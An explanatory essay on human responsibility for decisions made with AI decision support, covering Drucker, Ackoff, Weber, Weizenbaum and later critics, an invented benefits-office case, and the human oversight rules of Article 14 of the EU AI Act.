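# Human responsibility for decisions made with AI support: doing the right thing versus doing things right

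## What the two phrases mean, and what responsibility for a decision requires

In decision support, software estimates a risk, ranks a list of people or recommends a course of action, and a person formally decides. Officials, doctors, lenders and managers now make many of their decisions this way. The reviewer is the person who accepts or overrides the tool's output in a particular case, and an override is a decision against the tool's recommendation. Whether a human is responsible for the decision depends on what the reviewer could control and know, and on whether the question is how someone carried out a task or what the task was for. People tend to assume that a human is responsible because a human signs the decision.

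Management writers describe that difference with two phrases. Doing things right means carrying out a given task efficiently and by the rules, whatever its purpose. Doing the right thing means choosing an end worth pursuing and answering for that choice. A reviewer who checks every file and meets every deadline can be doing things right while serving a purpose that nobody should serve. Both phrases are older than today's AI, and the second originally had a less moral meaning than it now seems to have.

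### From Drucker to Ackoff

Peter Drucker (1909–2005), a management consultant and author, made the contrast famous. O'Toole (2021), in *Efficiency is concerned with doing things right*, traces an early version to Drucker's May 1963 article in the *Harvard Business Review* and the polished version to his 1974 book *Management*. O'Toole also found the same reversal of words in a text from 1869, but the complaint behind Drucker's version was his own. According to a lecture report collected by Popik in *Management is doing things right; leadership is doing the right things*, Drucker told an audience in 1964 that most businesses waste their resources on doing slightly better what they should not do at all.

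*The Drucker Quote Library*, from the Drucker Institute, gives the precise wording as "Efficiency is concerned with doing things right. Effectiveness is doing the right things." It lists as "frequently garbled" a version that ends in the singular, with "the right thing". The plural suggests a manager choosing which tasks are worth doing, whereas the singular suggests a matter of conscience.

Drucker used "right" to mean effective for the organisation. In a remark that Popik found in a 1969 book, he described an engineering department that quickly and precisely produces beautiful blueprints for the wrong product. The product is wrong because the company has no use for it, even if nobody behaved badly. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *Managing for Business Effectiveness*, Drucker called the best possible economic results the manager's first duty and said that even a company's social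 responsibilities depend on sound economic performance. He went further the following year in *Managing for Results*, calling economic performance the reason a business exists, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes. Later readers extended "right" to mean morally right, which may be a good extension but can't be attributed to Drucker.

Warren Bennis and Burt Nanus changed the line in *Leaders* (1985). Their version, which is the one most people now half remember, describes managers as those who do things right and leaders as "people who do the right thing". They had interviewed sixty successful chief executives and thirty prominent people from the public sector, and they thought that failing organisations tend to have too much management and too little leadership, so they handle the daily routine well but never ask whether anyone should be doing it. Their explanation stays close to Drucker's,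 because they equate vision and judgement with effectiveness, and the mastery of routines with efficiency. But they used the singular "right thing" and turned a distinction between activities into one between people. The interviews give little support for dividing people this way, because Bennis and Nanus picked people who had already succeeded and relied heavily on how those people saw themselves.

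"The right thing" easily took on a moral meaning, which is probably how most people hear it today. *Management and Leadership* (2020), a student post from Old Dominion University, says it calls for ethics and empathy. Gallup's *Leading or Managing?* objects that the division by rank demeans the manager's role and achieves little else. The division is also unhelpful for decisions made with AI support, since the person who sees that a purpose has gone wrong is often a junior one handling the case.

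Russell Ackoff, a systems theorist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued that people who get better at the wrong task make matters worse. Ackoff (2004), in *Transforming the Systems Movement*, credits Drucker with the distinction between doing things right and doing the right thing, and connects it to two kinds of change. A reformation changes the means by which a system pursues its objectives, and a transformation changes the objectives. Correcting a mistake brings people closer to whatever end they are pursuing, so if the end is wrong, they become, in Ackoff's word, "wronger". He concluded that it is better to do the right thing badly than the wrong thing well. He had made the same argument some years earlier in *A Lifetime of Systems Thinking*, published in The Systems Thinker.

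Ackoff's examples are rather sweeping. He argued that American prisons release people who are more likely to commit crimes than when they went in, so running the prisons better does not reduce crime. He also argued that American healthcare earns its revenue from the sick, so it is a system for treating illness and is poor at producing health. These examples illustrate his strong opinions but do not test them. His more durable point is that the objectives that need changing are usually the ones an organisation actually pursues, which may differ from the ones it announces. Deciding which objectives are wrong is also harder than Ackoff's tone suggests. The Open University's *Organisations, environmental management and innovation* asks students whether a more fuel-efficient car is doing the wrong thing better, and accepts that several answers are possible.

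Ackoff made the contrast a moral one and applied it to computers. He called doing the right things "wisdom" and doing things right "efficiency" (Universal Principles of Design, *Ackoff's Law*). In a 1988 address he argued that people can in principle specify the logic of efficiency and therefore program it, but that they would never be able to hand wisdom over to machines, because ethical judgement does not consist in conformity to rules. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had earlier drawn a related distinction between deciding and choosing. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, quote Ackoff's address to dispute it, and hold that large language models already generate wisdom of a kind. They define an artificial agent as wise when it behaves as its specification requires, and the specification includes an ethical theory. Somebody still has to pick that theory,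 so their definition leaves room for Ackoff's view.

Drucker had reached a similar conclusion from the practical side in *The manager and the moron*, a 1960s essay in McKinsey Quarterly. He wrote that the computer "makes no decisions; it only carries out orders", and concluded that its users must think harder about the criteria they give it. That described the computers of the time fairly well, but a tool that learns from thousands of past cases takes its criteria from those cases, including criteria that no one wrote down or would have defended. Its users have no less need to think about what they want to achieve, but they can now skip that thinking much more easily.

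### Weber's older version

Max Weber (1864–1920), the German social theorist, had made a comparable distinction in *Economy and Society*, published after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* describes rationalisation as the theme on which the main interpretations of his work converge. The growth of rule-bound institutions was a large part of what Weber meant by rationalisation.

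Formal rationality, in Weber's sense, concerns procedure. An economy, a legal system or a bureaucracy is formally rational to the extent that people can calculate and predict what will happen in it. According to Jon Elster's chapter in Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), this requires an office to have general rules, a hierarchy, and full-time officials with special training. It requires a court to consider only the unambiguous, general features of a case. The official asks which rule covers the case and applies it. Substantively rational systems aim at some result, such as a particular distribution of income or of chances in life, so their officials ask what a decision will bring about.

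Formal and substantive rationality loosely resemble Drucker's pair. Efficiency is getting the most from one's means, whereas formal rationality, as Elster reads it, mostly consists of applying general rules to individual cases. "Doing things right" covers both virtues, but they sometimes conflict, as when an office follows its rules faithfully and is very slow. Substantive rationality does not guarantee a good end. The reference entry *formal rationality* lists status, equality and social justice among the values that might supply the end, and sets no limit on what others could. Weber himself called the concept "full of ambiguities", in a line Elwell quotes in *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*.

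Weber used "formal rationality" to describe institutions. Elwell equates it with an individual's calculation of means to ends, a common reading that Elster considers a mistake. The staff of a formally rational office need not share its purposes, or even know them. Elster points out that they may do what the office requires out of duty or fear for their careers.

Following a rule is a matter of technique, but it can also serve a moral end. Two households with the same income and the same number of children should get the same support, whether or not the official likes them, and a general rule is the most reliable known way to ensure this. But Weber also thought that formal equality before the law did little for people without property and suited those who already held economic power. Elster adds that a procedure may serve the powerful even if they did not set it up for that purpose. A rule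 can therefore treat people equally and still favour the powerful. An official who waives a debt for a polite claimant but enforces it against a rude one is kind to the first and unfair to the second. Equal treatment is one of the purposes of a public office, so an official who departs from the rule for the sake of a better end should give a reason that would also apply to the next similar case.

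Software has the same strength and weakness as formal procedure. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the case of a student who applies for a loan with no credit history. A human adviser might learn that the applicant is a student and qualifies for a special offer. An automated system that never asks about student status cannot take it into account. A human adviser may also lend less readily to people of colour, but Goetze doubts that the consistency of a fixed procedure would solve this problem, since a system built on past decisions tends to reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them and so applies the same bad standard to everyone.

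### A benefits office in four versions

The two questions can have different answers, as an invented case shows. A city benefits office pays housing support to 20,000 households. Each month a tool compares what households have declared with payroll records and lists the 300 most likely to have been overpaid. A reviewer looks at each case and decides whether to demand repayment. Suppose that in a typical month 180 of the 300 were overpaid, and the tool listed the other 120 by mistake, for example by treating an annual bonus as a monthly wage. Suppose also that in 50 of the 180 overpaid cases the office itself made the mistake, the family has long since spent the money, and the law allows the office to waive the debt.

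In the first case, an office has a good aim and carries it out well. It aims to give every household what the law entitles it to and to ensure that nobody suffers for the office's errors. Reviewers open each file, find the 120 mistakes, waive the 50 debts and send 130 letters. Because the tool searches only for overpayments, the office also checks a sample of other files for underpayments.

In a second case, the office has the same aim but does the work badly. It is short of staff, so the reviewers confirm all 300 names without opening the files. As a result, the office wrongly sends 170 letters, 120 to people who owe nothing and 50 to people whose debts it meant to waive. This failure is serious, but the office can recognise it by its own standard. When an audit finds it, the remedy is to do the job properly.

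In the third version, the end is bad and the execution is good. The head of the office has promised to bring in as much money as possible by the end of the year. Reviewers open every file and drop the 120 false matches, since a demand that fails on appeal brings in nothing. They send 180 accurate, lawful and punctual letters, including the 50 for forgivable debts, because a waiver also brings in nothing. Nobody looks for families who have been underpaid. An auditor who compares each file with the rules finds no fault. If the supplier improves the tool to find 90 forgivable debts a month instead of 50, the office will collect on all 90, which is the kind of result Ackoff warned about.

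The last office combines the revenue target with careless work and sends all 300 letters without reading them. That month, it sends the same letters as the well-meaning, careless office. The two offices act differently only after someone discovers the errors. The well-meaning office writes to all 170 households to apologise, while the revenue-driven office withdraws only the demands it expects to lose.

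This version also shows where Ackoff overstated his case. Suppose out-of-date addresses stop 20 of the 50 letters about forgivable debts from arriving. Correcting the addresses would help the office do more harm, which fits Ackoff's rule. But correcting the 120 false matches would spare 120 households a demand for money they do not owe, an improvement even if the office's target is bad. His rule holds for mistakes that get in the way of the wrong end, but many mistakes only hurt people, and those are worth correcting whatever the end.

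Six in ten of the tool's flags are correct in all four offices, so no one could tell the offices apart by measuring its accuracy. People could also disagree about whether the revenue target is wrong. A finance minister might argue that the office cannot pay other poor households with money it fails to recover, and that waivers reward whoever spends fastest. This is a disagreement about what the office should aim for, which a reviewer can take up with the minister but better software will not settle.

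### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. Goetze sets out the standard philosophical view, which is that responsibility has two conditions. The control condition requires that the person was in control of the actions that brought the outcome about. The knowledge condition, which philosophers call the epistemic condition, requires that the person was in a position to know what they were doing. When a system decides entirely by itself, it is doubtful whether anyone meets either condition. When a system only supports the decision, the reviewer's signature appears to show that the reviewer meets both, which is one reason organisations find the arrangement attractive.

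A reviewer with two minutes for each file and a supervisor who queries every override has the formal power to say no but little real power to do so. Responsibility also depends on what the reviewer was "in a position to" know. If the payslip showing the annual bonus was in the file, a reviewer with time to read it could have known that the household owed nothing, so not having looked is a poor excuse. If the screen showed only a name and a risk score, not knowing is a much better excuse.

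Both conditions apply separately to the task and to its purpose. In the office with the revenue target and the careful staff, reviewers control whether each letter is accurate, and the head of the office controls the target. The head therefore bears most of the blame for the 50 lawful but harsh demands. A reviewer may still share some of it if they understood what the target was doing to people and could have objected with little harm to themselves. How much they share depends on how much objecting would have harmed them.

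Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking for oneself, threatens the knowledge condition in work with decision support. It leads to two sorts of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a reviewer passes over an obvious overpayment in a file that is not on the month's list. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the reviewer demands repayment even though the exonerating payslip is in the same folder. (Ackoff used "omission" and "commission" more broadly, for anything managers wrongly fail to do or wrongly do.) Automation bias is primarily a failure to do things right, and a reviewer who avoids it by checking everything may still be working towards a bad target.

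Accountability is an arrangement under which someone must explain a decision and can face sanctions for it. It differs from moral responsibility, although people confuse the two in everyday speech. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* separates the everyday practice of praise and blame from accountability frameworks, the organised systems of rules that particular groups or institutions use to reward or punish specific behaviour. It argues that such frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot. In Goetze's example, a loan applicant turned down by a human adviser can ask for the reasons and, if they are poor, complain to the adviser's supervisor or to a regulator. Asking a computer the same questions is pointless if its makers have not equipped it to answer them. Goetze reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the conclusion that, because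 a computer can never be held accountable, it "must never make a management decision".

A person can be accountable without being to blame. The new head of the benefits office must explain to the city council why wrong letters went out last year, though someone else was in charge then. A person can also be to blame without being held accountable. An analyst who knew that the tool misread bonuses and kept quiet is to blame, but may never have to answer for it. Arrangements for accountability tend to focus on whether things were done right rather than whether the right thing was done, because a skipped step leaves a trace in the file, while a badly chosen target usually comes as an instruction from above. As a result, hardly anyone in an office may be accountable for the purpose of a procedure, even when everyone is accountable for following it.

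Legal liability is narrower still. It means that a court can order someone to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability it does not. A manufacturer of hazardous materials, for example, may have to pay for the harm they cause even after taking every proper precaution. Goetze recounts that the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers should also be strictly liable for their products. Such a rule determines who pays, but it does not show, and is not meant to show, that the person who pays had the control or knowledge that blame requires.

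All three become harder to apply when many people are involved. Responsibility is diffuse when so many people contribute to an outcome that none seems answerable for it. One wrong letter from the benefits office may involve a council that set a savings target, a supplier that chose the payroll data, a manager who fixed the length of the monthly list, a reviewer who confirmed the name and a clerk who posted the envelope. Each can truthfully describe their own part as small and ordinary, which leaves the household that received the letter to work out whom to contact. Goetze observes that even when several contributors partly meet the conditions of control and knowledge, it may be hard to assign any one of them more than a small share of the blame. Philosophers disagree about whether some of the blame then falls on nobody, which they call a responsibility gap.

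## The view that people must choose the ends themselves

One way to ensure that someone can be blamed for a decision is to reserve certain choices for people. Writers who take this view accept that software can help people carry out a purpose, but they object to using it to choose the purpose or to make grave judgments that no person has adopted as their own. Most of them would object even if the software performed well.

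### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen and later became a professor of computer science at MIT. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in a user's typed sentences and turning them into questions. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what computers should not do.

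The book separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that a programmer can eventually write down. Choosing is the product of judgment, which can take account of emotions. Judgment can also compare apples and oranges without first converting both into numbers, according to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the invented benefits office, a program decides when it ranks 20,000 households by likely overpayment, and a person chooses when they settle how much a family's hardship should count against the city's money. Weizenbaum feared that people were forgetting how to say "what is worth counting and why", as quoted in Invention and Technology's *Joe and Eliza*.

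In a passage that Berry reproduces in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "ought not be given such tasks". He gave two reasons. Even when a computer reached the correct decision, it would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". And since nobody yet had a way of making computers wise, nobody ought yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The second reason would no longer apply if computers could be made wise, but Weizenbaum meant the first to be permanent.

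Weizenbaum also worried about responsibility. In 1972 he wrote that humans are no longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people with no basis for challenging it. But he criticized people as well as machines. Berry notes that he quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum thought computers had strengthened an existing habit of treating reason as calculation, a habit that can let a person sign every decision without choosing anything.

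### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between judgment and "reckoning", his term for the calculation that present-day computers can do. Any description of the world leaves things out, whether a person or a machine produces it. In Smith's view, computers have no stake in what they describe. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, 2021) quotes his remark that "so far, nothing matters to them". Unlike a computer calculating a risk score, a reviewer who cares what happens to a household has a reason to ask what its file omits. By saying "so far", Smith left open whether computers might change in this respect, as Weizenbaum did with wisdom.

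Management scholars then applied the idea to organisations. Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020), in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, took their title from E. M. Forster's story about people who depend on a machine for everything. They warned that algorithmic decision-making puts formal rationality above substantive rationality, in Weber's terms. Moser and colleagues developed this warning into a longer argument, which begins with how values enter a decision.

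Reckoning can use a value only if someone has fixed it beforehand in a form that a computer can process. People label the training examples as correct or incorrect, or they set the system's goal, and the value then becomes another input. Moser and colleagues rely on the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) for their account of judgment. A person in an unclear situation imagines what each course of action would be like, and so finds out which values are at stake. Dewey held that the standard "is formed in the process of practical judgment", so anyone who merely applies a standard from outside is not judging.

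Suppose the benefits office overpaid a family because their son started an apprenticeship and nobody reported his wage. The office waives debts that it caused, but the family caused this one. Repayment would force the son to leave the apprenticeship for a better-paid job with no prospects. A reviewer may conclude that housing support is partly meant to help people stop needing it. The office had never stated that aim, and no improvement to a tool for finding overpayments would have produced it.

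If cases can reveal what the goal should have been, an office that sets its goal in advance and hands over every case also gives up some of its power to set goals. This is the strongest part of the argument and the main disagreement with people who would fix the goal and let the most accurate procedure decide the cases. But the argument doesn't require a person to judge all 20,000 households. Reviewers could study a sample of difficult cases every few months and revise the goal, which would take much less work.

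### How reliance could weaken judgment

Moser and colleagues also argue that reliance on reckoning changes morality itself. Moral norms guide decisions, but decisions also alter the norms, because people keep the ways of settling conflicts that have worked for them. Judgment can include calculation, but calculation alone excludes judgment, so reckoning can replace judgment and not the reverse. Anyone who wants a calculating system to be ethical must first rewrite ethics as something it can calculate. Moser and colleagues call this reshaping of judgment into a kind of reckoning "ontological assimilation".

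They describe three scenarios. In the bleakest, algorithms lead and morality eventually becomes algorithmic. In a more hopeful one, which they associate with the movement for "responsible AI", human judgment stays in charge and AI is a tool like a thermometer or a screwdriver. In the third, which they think describes the present, judgment and reckoning already shape decisions together and AI is changing people's sense of what they ought to do. They argue that people in this situation may drift towards the bleakest scenario because they believe they are in full control and stop paying attention.

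To show that the hopeful scenario is naive, they examine three proposals from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's 2019 book on responsible AI:

- Designers can translate values into technical requirements. Moser and colleagues reply that this is assimilation under another name.
- Designers can build systems that reason morally for themselves, for example by learning from surveys of what the public prefers. The reply is that a popular preference may be wrong.
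- Professions can bind developers with codes of conduct. Moser and colleagues answer that such codes have a poor record of controlling behaviour.

The objection to technical requirements would also apply to laws, since legislators translate values into fixed requirements before any case arises. Judges still have much to decide under those laws. Fixing a requirement in advance is a problem only if no one can reopen it later.

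Moser and colleagues offer only illustrations to support their claim that people are losing the ability to judge. Owners of fitness trackers learn to think of health as a set of numbers. Children who talk to voice assistants pick up a commanding tone that their parents find rude. Several drivers in Marseille followed an outdated navigation system into the harbour. Tools plainly change habits, but none of these examples includes a measurement of anyone's moral judgment before and after, and the drivers were mistaken about their route, not their purpose. Moser and colleagues call their essay a "disciplined provocation", which is a fair description.

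Arendt's political thought suggests a mechanism that does not require anyone's moral faculties to decay. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (Herzog, 2021) takes three ideas from Arendt. Plurality means that people meet as equals but remain distinct individuals, each more than a list of features. Natality is the human power to begin something new. Judgment means assessing a particular case while imagining how it looks to other people. Herzog argues that an algorithm differs on all three counts. It sorts people into categories, and more data only makes the categories finer. It projects past patterns into the future. Nobody can persuade it, so a person who wants another result can only try to game it.

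Herzog imagines a team of caseworkers who meet every day to share out their cases, until their managers replace the meeting with software that assigns them. The work may go faster, but the meeting also gave caseworkers a chance to mention that six families had the same trouble, and that perhaps the team should pursue a different goal. They are still allowed to raise such things, but no longer have a regular time and place to do so. Herzog expects the middle and lower ranks and people who use public services to lose these opportunities, while executives keep their meetings. She offers no measurements, but an employer could check the claim by counting how often staff proposals change a policy before and after it adopts such software.

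### What others owe a person facing a grave decision

Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, focuses on the person the decision affects. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that a defendant or patient would lose something if an AI system decided their case, even if the system always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

They would lose recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are persons. In a grave decision, Susienka argues, this requires someone to "bear the moral weight". A human being has to endorse the judgment for this particular person, understand what it will do to their life, and tell them. A judge who reads out a machine's sentence without endorsing it only reports a result. The argument is strongest where someone already has a duty to the person concerned,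 as a doctor has to a patient. It differs from the worry about responsibility gaps because it applies even when nothing has gone wrong and there is no blame to assign.

Susienka thinks that people who hand over a decision also lose an occasion to question the law. A judge who must personally impose a harsh sentence has to consider whether the law is a good one. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Making grave individual decisions is therefore one way officials notice that an end is wrong, which connects the argument from dignity to the argument about ends.

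She goes too far when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor's prognosis depends on what happened to earlier patients, and a patient would be unwise to ignore it. Her more defensible point is that somebody still has to decide whether a probability fits a particular patient and whether treatment should follow from it.

If the system makes fewer mistakes than the judge, insisting on the judge means that some people go to prison who would otherwise have gone home. Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes decide, all things considered, to let the AI decide, but she asks the society to admit what it is giving up. She therefore treats dignity as one serious consideration among several, and leaves open how many additional errors a society should accept to keep the decision human.

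### Whether machines can judge

The view combines two claims that need different evidence: that machines cannot judge, and that only a person can take responsibility for a judgment, whoever or whatever reached it.

Much of the case against machine judgment describes systems that are now outdated. In 2021 Moser and colleagues explained machine learning through programs that recognise cats in pictures or win at Go, and Herzog wrote that the achievements of AI were all "highly domain-specific". She gave the example of an IBM program that invented recipes, and wrote that it could never realise that the friends you have invited would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. A general-purpose chatbot in 2026, given a description of that evening, would probably suggest ordering pizza and talking.

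The older description still fits many tools that offices use. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) recalls automated welfare systems in the United States that turned away people who clearly qualified. A homeless applicant, for example, might be rejected for lacking the fixed address that the intake system required. Jemielniak concludes that AI systems work within a fixed definition of the problem and cannot question it. That is true of a risk score or an intake form, but not of current language models, which can read the same application, point out that the address rule makes no sense for a homeless person, and suggest an alternative. They can also criticise a revenue target if asked.

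Language models also don't quite fit the picture of values as fixed inputs. Their developers shape their dispositions in advance with written guidelines and human ratings, but the models weigh conflicting considerations in each case, and people also bring to their cases an upbringing they did not choose. However, a hundred human reviewers disagree with one another, which can reveal that a policy is doubtful, while one model used in a hundred offices brings much the same dispositions to all of them. Arendt's point about plurality has therefore held up better than the claim that AI works in only one domain at a time.

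Herzog also wrote that algorithms may find new means "but cannot find new ends". *Rethinking artificial intelligence from an entity to an organizing capability*, in the Journal of Management Studies, takes the opposite view, that AI can change how organisations define their goals, partly by revealing new patterns. If so, Herzog underestimated the technology, but Moser and colleagues have more reason to worry, because an organisation's goals could change without anyone choosing the new ones.

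Defenders of the claim can fall back on a stricter idea of judgment. Smith requires that something matter to the judge. Susienka accepts that AI systems pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings, but says that they lack self-consciousness, emotions and the bodily vulnerability that people share. A system's good answers don't show whether anything matters to it, so progress in AI does not refute this version of the claim. But if only a vulnerable being can judge, saying that a system cannot judge no longer implies that its decisions are worse, and the claim becomes one about who is entitled to decide.

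The remaining claim, that only a person can answer for a judgment, does not depend on people being the better reasoners. A judge can explain a sentence to the person who must serve it, face questions about it, lose the post over it and regret it years later. Susienka goes further, writing that even if an AI system could bear the moral weight, people would still have to ask whether they should pass it to something that lacks the obligations they have to one another. A critic could answer that a society might give a machine an office with duties attached, as it does with a newly appointed judge. Susienka's reply would then have to rest on the moral conviction that the relationship between human beings has value, which many people share but no experiment will confirm or refute.

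The claim that people must choose the ends themselves therefore still holds, but better machines make it harder to follow in practice. Standing behind a decision requires understanding the reasons for it and being able to refuse it. A doctor who signs a diagnosis without being able to assess its grounds does not bear its weight in Susienka's sense, even if the form names the doctor as responsible. Unless people keep enough skill to follow the machine's reasoning, their approval becomes a formality. The worry that people will lose the habit of judgment is unproven, but it matters most here, because the person who signs would need that habit.

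### An idealised human judge

All these arguments compare the machine with a person who listens, imagines and reconsiders. Przegalinska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, objects that real organisations seldom meet this standard. She was responding to Jemielniak's argument that AI discourages organisations from asking whether they have the right target.

Przegalinska replies that organisations discouraged that question long before they had AI. In 1978 the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described "single-loop learning", in which an organisation responds to an error by changing its behaviour but not the norms behind it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster showed how ordinary routines can keep people from recognising that something is going wrong. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, adds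 that hiring and promotion were biased before algorithms arrived, and that AI makes the bias measurable. Przegalinska also points out that people can examine and challenge the logic of a formal system in ways that are difficult with a manager's discretion. She thinks the useful comparison is between people with the tool and people without it, and calls the evidence on which group more readily reconsiders its aims "genuinely mixed".

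Jemielniak had anticipated part of this. In his article he grants that people fall short of perfect rationality but, following the economist Herbert Simon, denies that this is a defect. Organisations always decide with limited information and unclear preferences, and they often discover what they want by deciding. This is a good answer to the complaint that people calculate badly. But Jemielniak values people for questioning their aims, and his argument does not answer Przegalinska's complaint that they fail at this too.

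In a better reply, Herzog admits that she has idealised both the algorithm and the human alternative, and says that anyone choosing between them must look at how each would work in the particular setting. To remedy the failings of a single official, she often proposes a diverse group that discusses the case face to face. Susienka treats human failings as a reason to improve people and institutions, and sees the turn to AI as a sign of giving up on both. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and takes the result as a reason to ask how so much mistrust arose. Her hope for better people and institutions is reasonable, but it will not help a defendant who faces a biased judge next week. She would not stop such a defendant from choosing an AI judge.

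The objection that this view idealises human decision-makers seriously weakens the claim that human decisions are better. It does less to weaken the claim that people can stand behind their decisions, because a mediocre judge can still give reasons and face an appeal. But it also applies to the argument from dignity, because a judge who decides a case in two minutes without looking up bears its moral weight no more than a machine does. If people have a right to a human decision, they must have a right to an attentive one, which takes time and staff. An organisation that adopted the tool to save money may be unwilling to pay for either.

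### Which decisions to keep

Weizenbaum reserved whole kinds of work for people. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. Moser and colleagues would use AI for reckoning but not for judgment, a rule that is hard to apply because most jobs involve both.

Herzog offers questions that an organisation can ask about any decision. Is it fair to treat people according to categories fixed in advance, or do their differences matter? Should existing patterns continue? Do people agree on the goal and on what would count as success? Where the categories fit, the patterns are acceptable and the goal is settled, she is happy to use an algorithm. Social work does not meet these conditions, because part of the job is to find out, together with the client, what the help is for. Other considerations can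 outweigh the reasons her questions provide. In an emergency, for example, speed may matter more.

Susienka would protect decisions about liberty, health and personal relationships, and leave the exact boundary to public debate. She allows exceptions for people who would rather have an AI decide, and for some cases where the alternative is a long delay.

In the benefits office, these tests would let software match payroll records, calculate the amounts and process a small repayment from a household that can easily afford it. People would decide whether to reclaim a debt when a family could lose its home as a result. They would also decide which debts to forgive and what the office is trying to achieve. Reserving the choice of ends for people does not ensure that they choose well. The head of the office set the revenue target without any suggestion from a machine. The view also needs a way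 for reviewers, claimants or the council to challenge the end that the head has chosen.

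## The view that a person must make or be able to overturn each decision

European lawmakers have mostly asked for less than Weizenbaum or Susienka did. They allow software in nearly any kind of decision as long as a person makes the final decision or can overturn it. Human oversight, in this sense, requires that a person can understand, monitor and stop or overturn an AI system's output. This approach is politically appealing because legislators don't have to agree on which decisions are too grave for a machine, and organisations can keep their tools.

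Supporters of oversight argue that a person can catch the tool's mistakes. A tool that reads an annual bonus as a monthly wage will do so every time, whereas a person who opens the file can see that the payment is a bonus. Review helps only where the reviewer's mistakes differ from the tool's, so a reviewer who sees only the tool's score adds very little. Supporters also want someone to be responsible. A reviewer who has the power to refuse each letter and enough information to know when to refuse meets the conditions of control and knowledge, and the household has somebody to complain to. A reviewer can also consider facts that nobody entered in a database.

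This view leaves the purpose of the work largely unquestioned. In the invented benefits office, a reviewer can cancel any letter but not the revenue target. Overseeing single cases therefore mainly helps people do things right, although repeated overrides in similar cases may show managers that something is wrong with the policy itself.

A person can also sign off on a decision without examining it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns that a computer's recommendation can seem infallible, and that officials may follow it to reduce their responsibility. He quotes other researchers' concern that people "rubber stamp" such decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. A law on oversight therefore has to require more than a human's presence.

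### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Some systems are high-risk because an annex to the Act lists their use, and others because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The benefits office's tool would fall under the annex, which covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

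The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the software supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer. The duties in Article 14 fall on providers. Its first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to design a system with a suitable interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

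Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which makes the reviewer a final safeguard. Because the aim covers fundamental rights, the reviewer can question some ends as well as means. A policy that discriminates would count as a risk, though a harsh but lawful revenue target probably would not.

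Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly. A supplier that knows its tool confuses bonuses with wages would have to tell the city.
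- Point (b) concerns automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.
- Point (c) requires that they can interpret the output correctly. A reviewer should know, for example, whether a score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance of overpayment or just a high place on the list.
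- Point (d) gives them the power to override. In any particular situation they must be able to leave the system unused, or to disregard or reverse its output.
- Point (e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt.

Point (d) comes closest to the idea that a person must be able to overturn each decision. It gives reviewers that power, but the Act does not specify how much time they need to use it or whether a supervisor may question every override.

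Paragraph 5 is more specific, but covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

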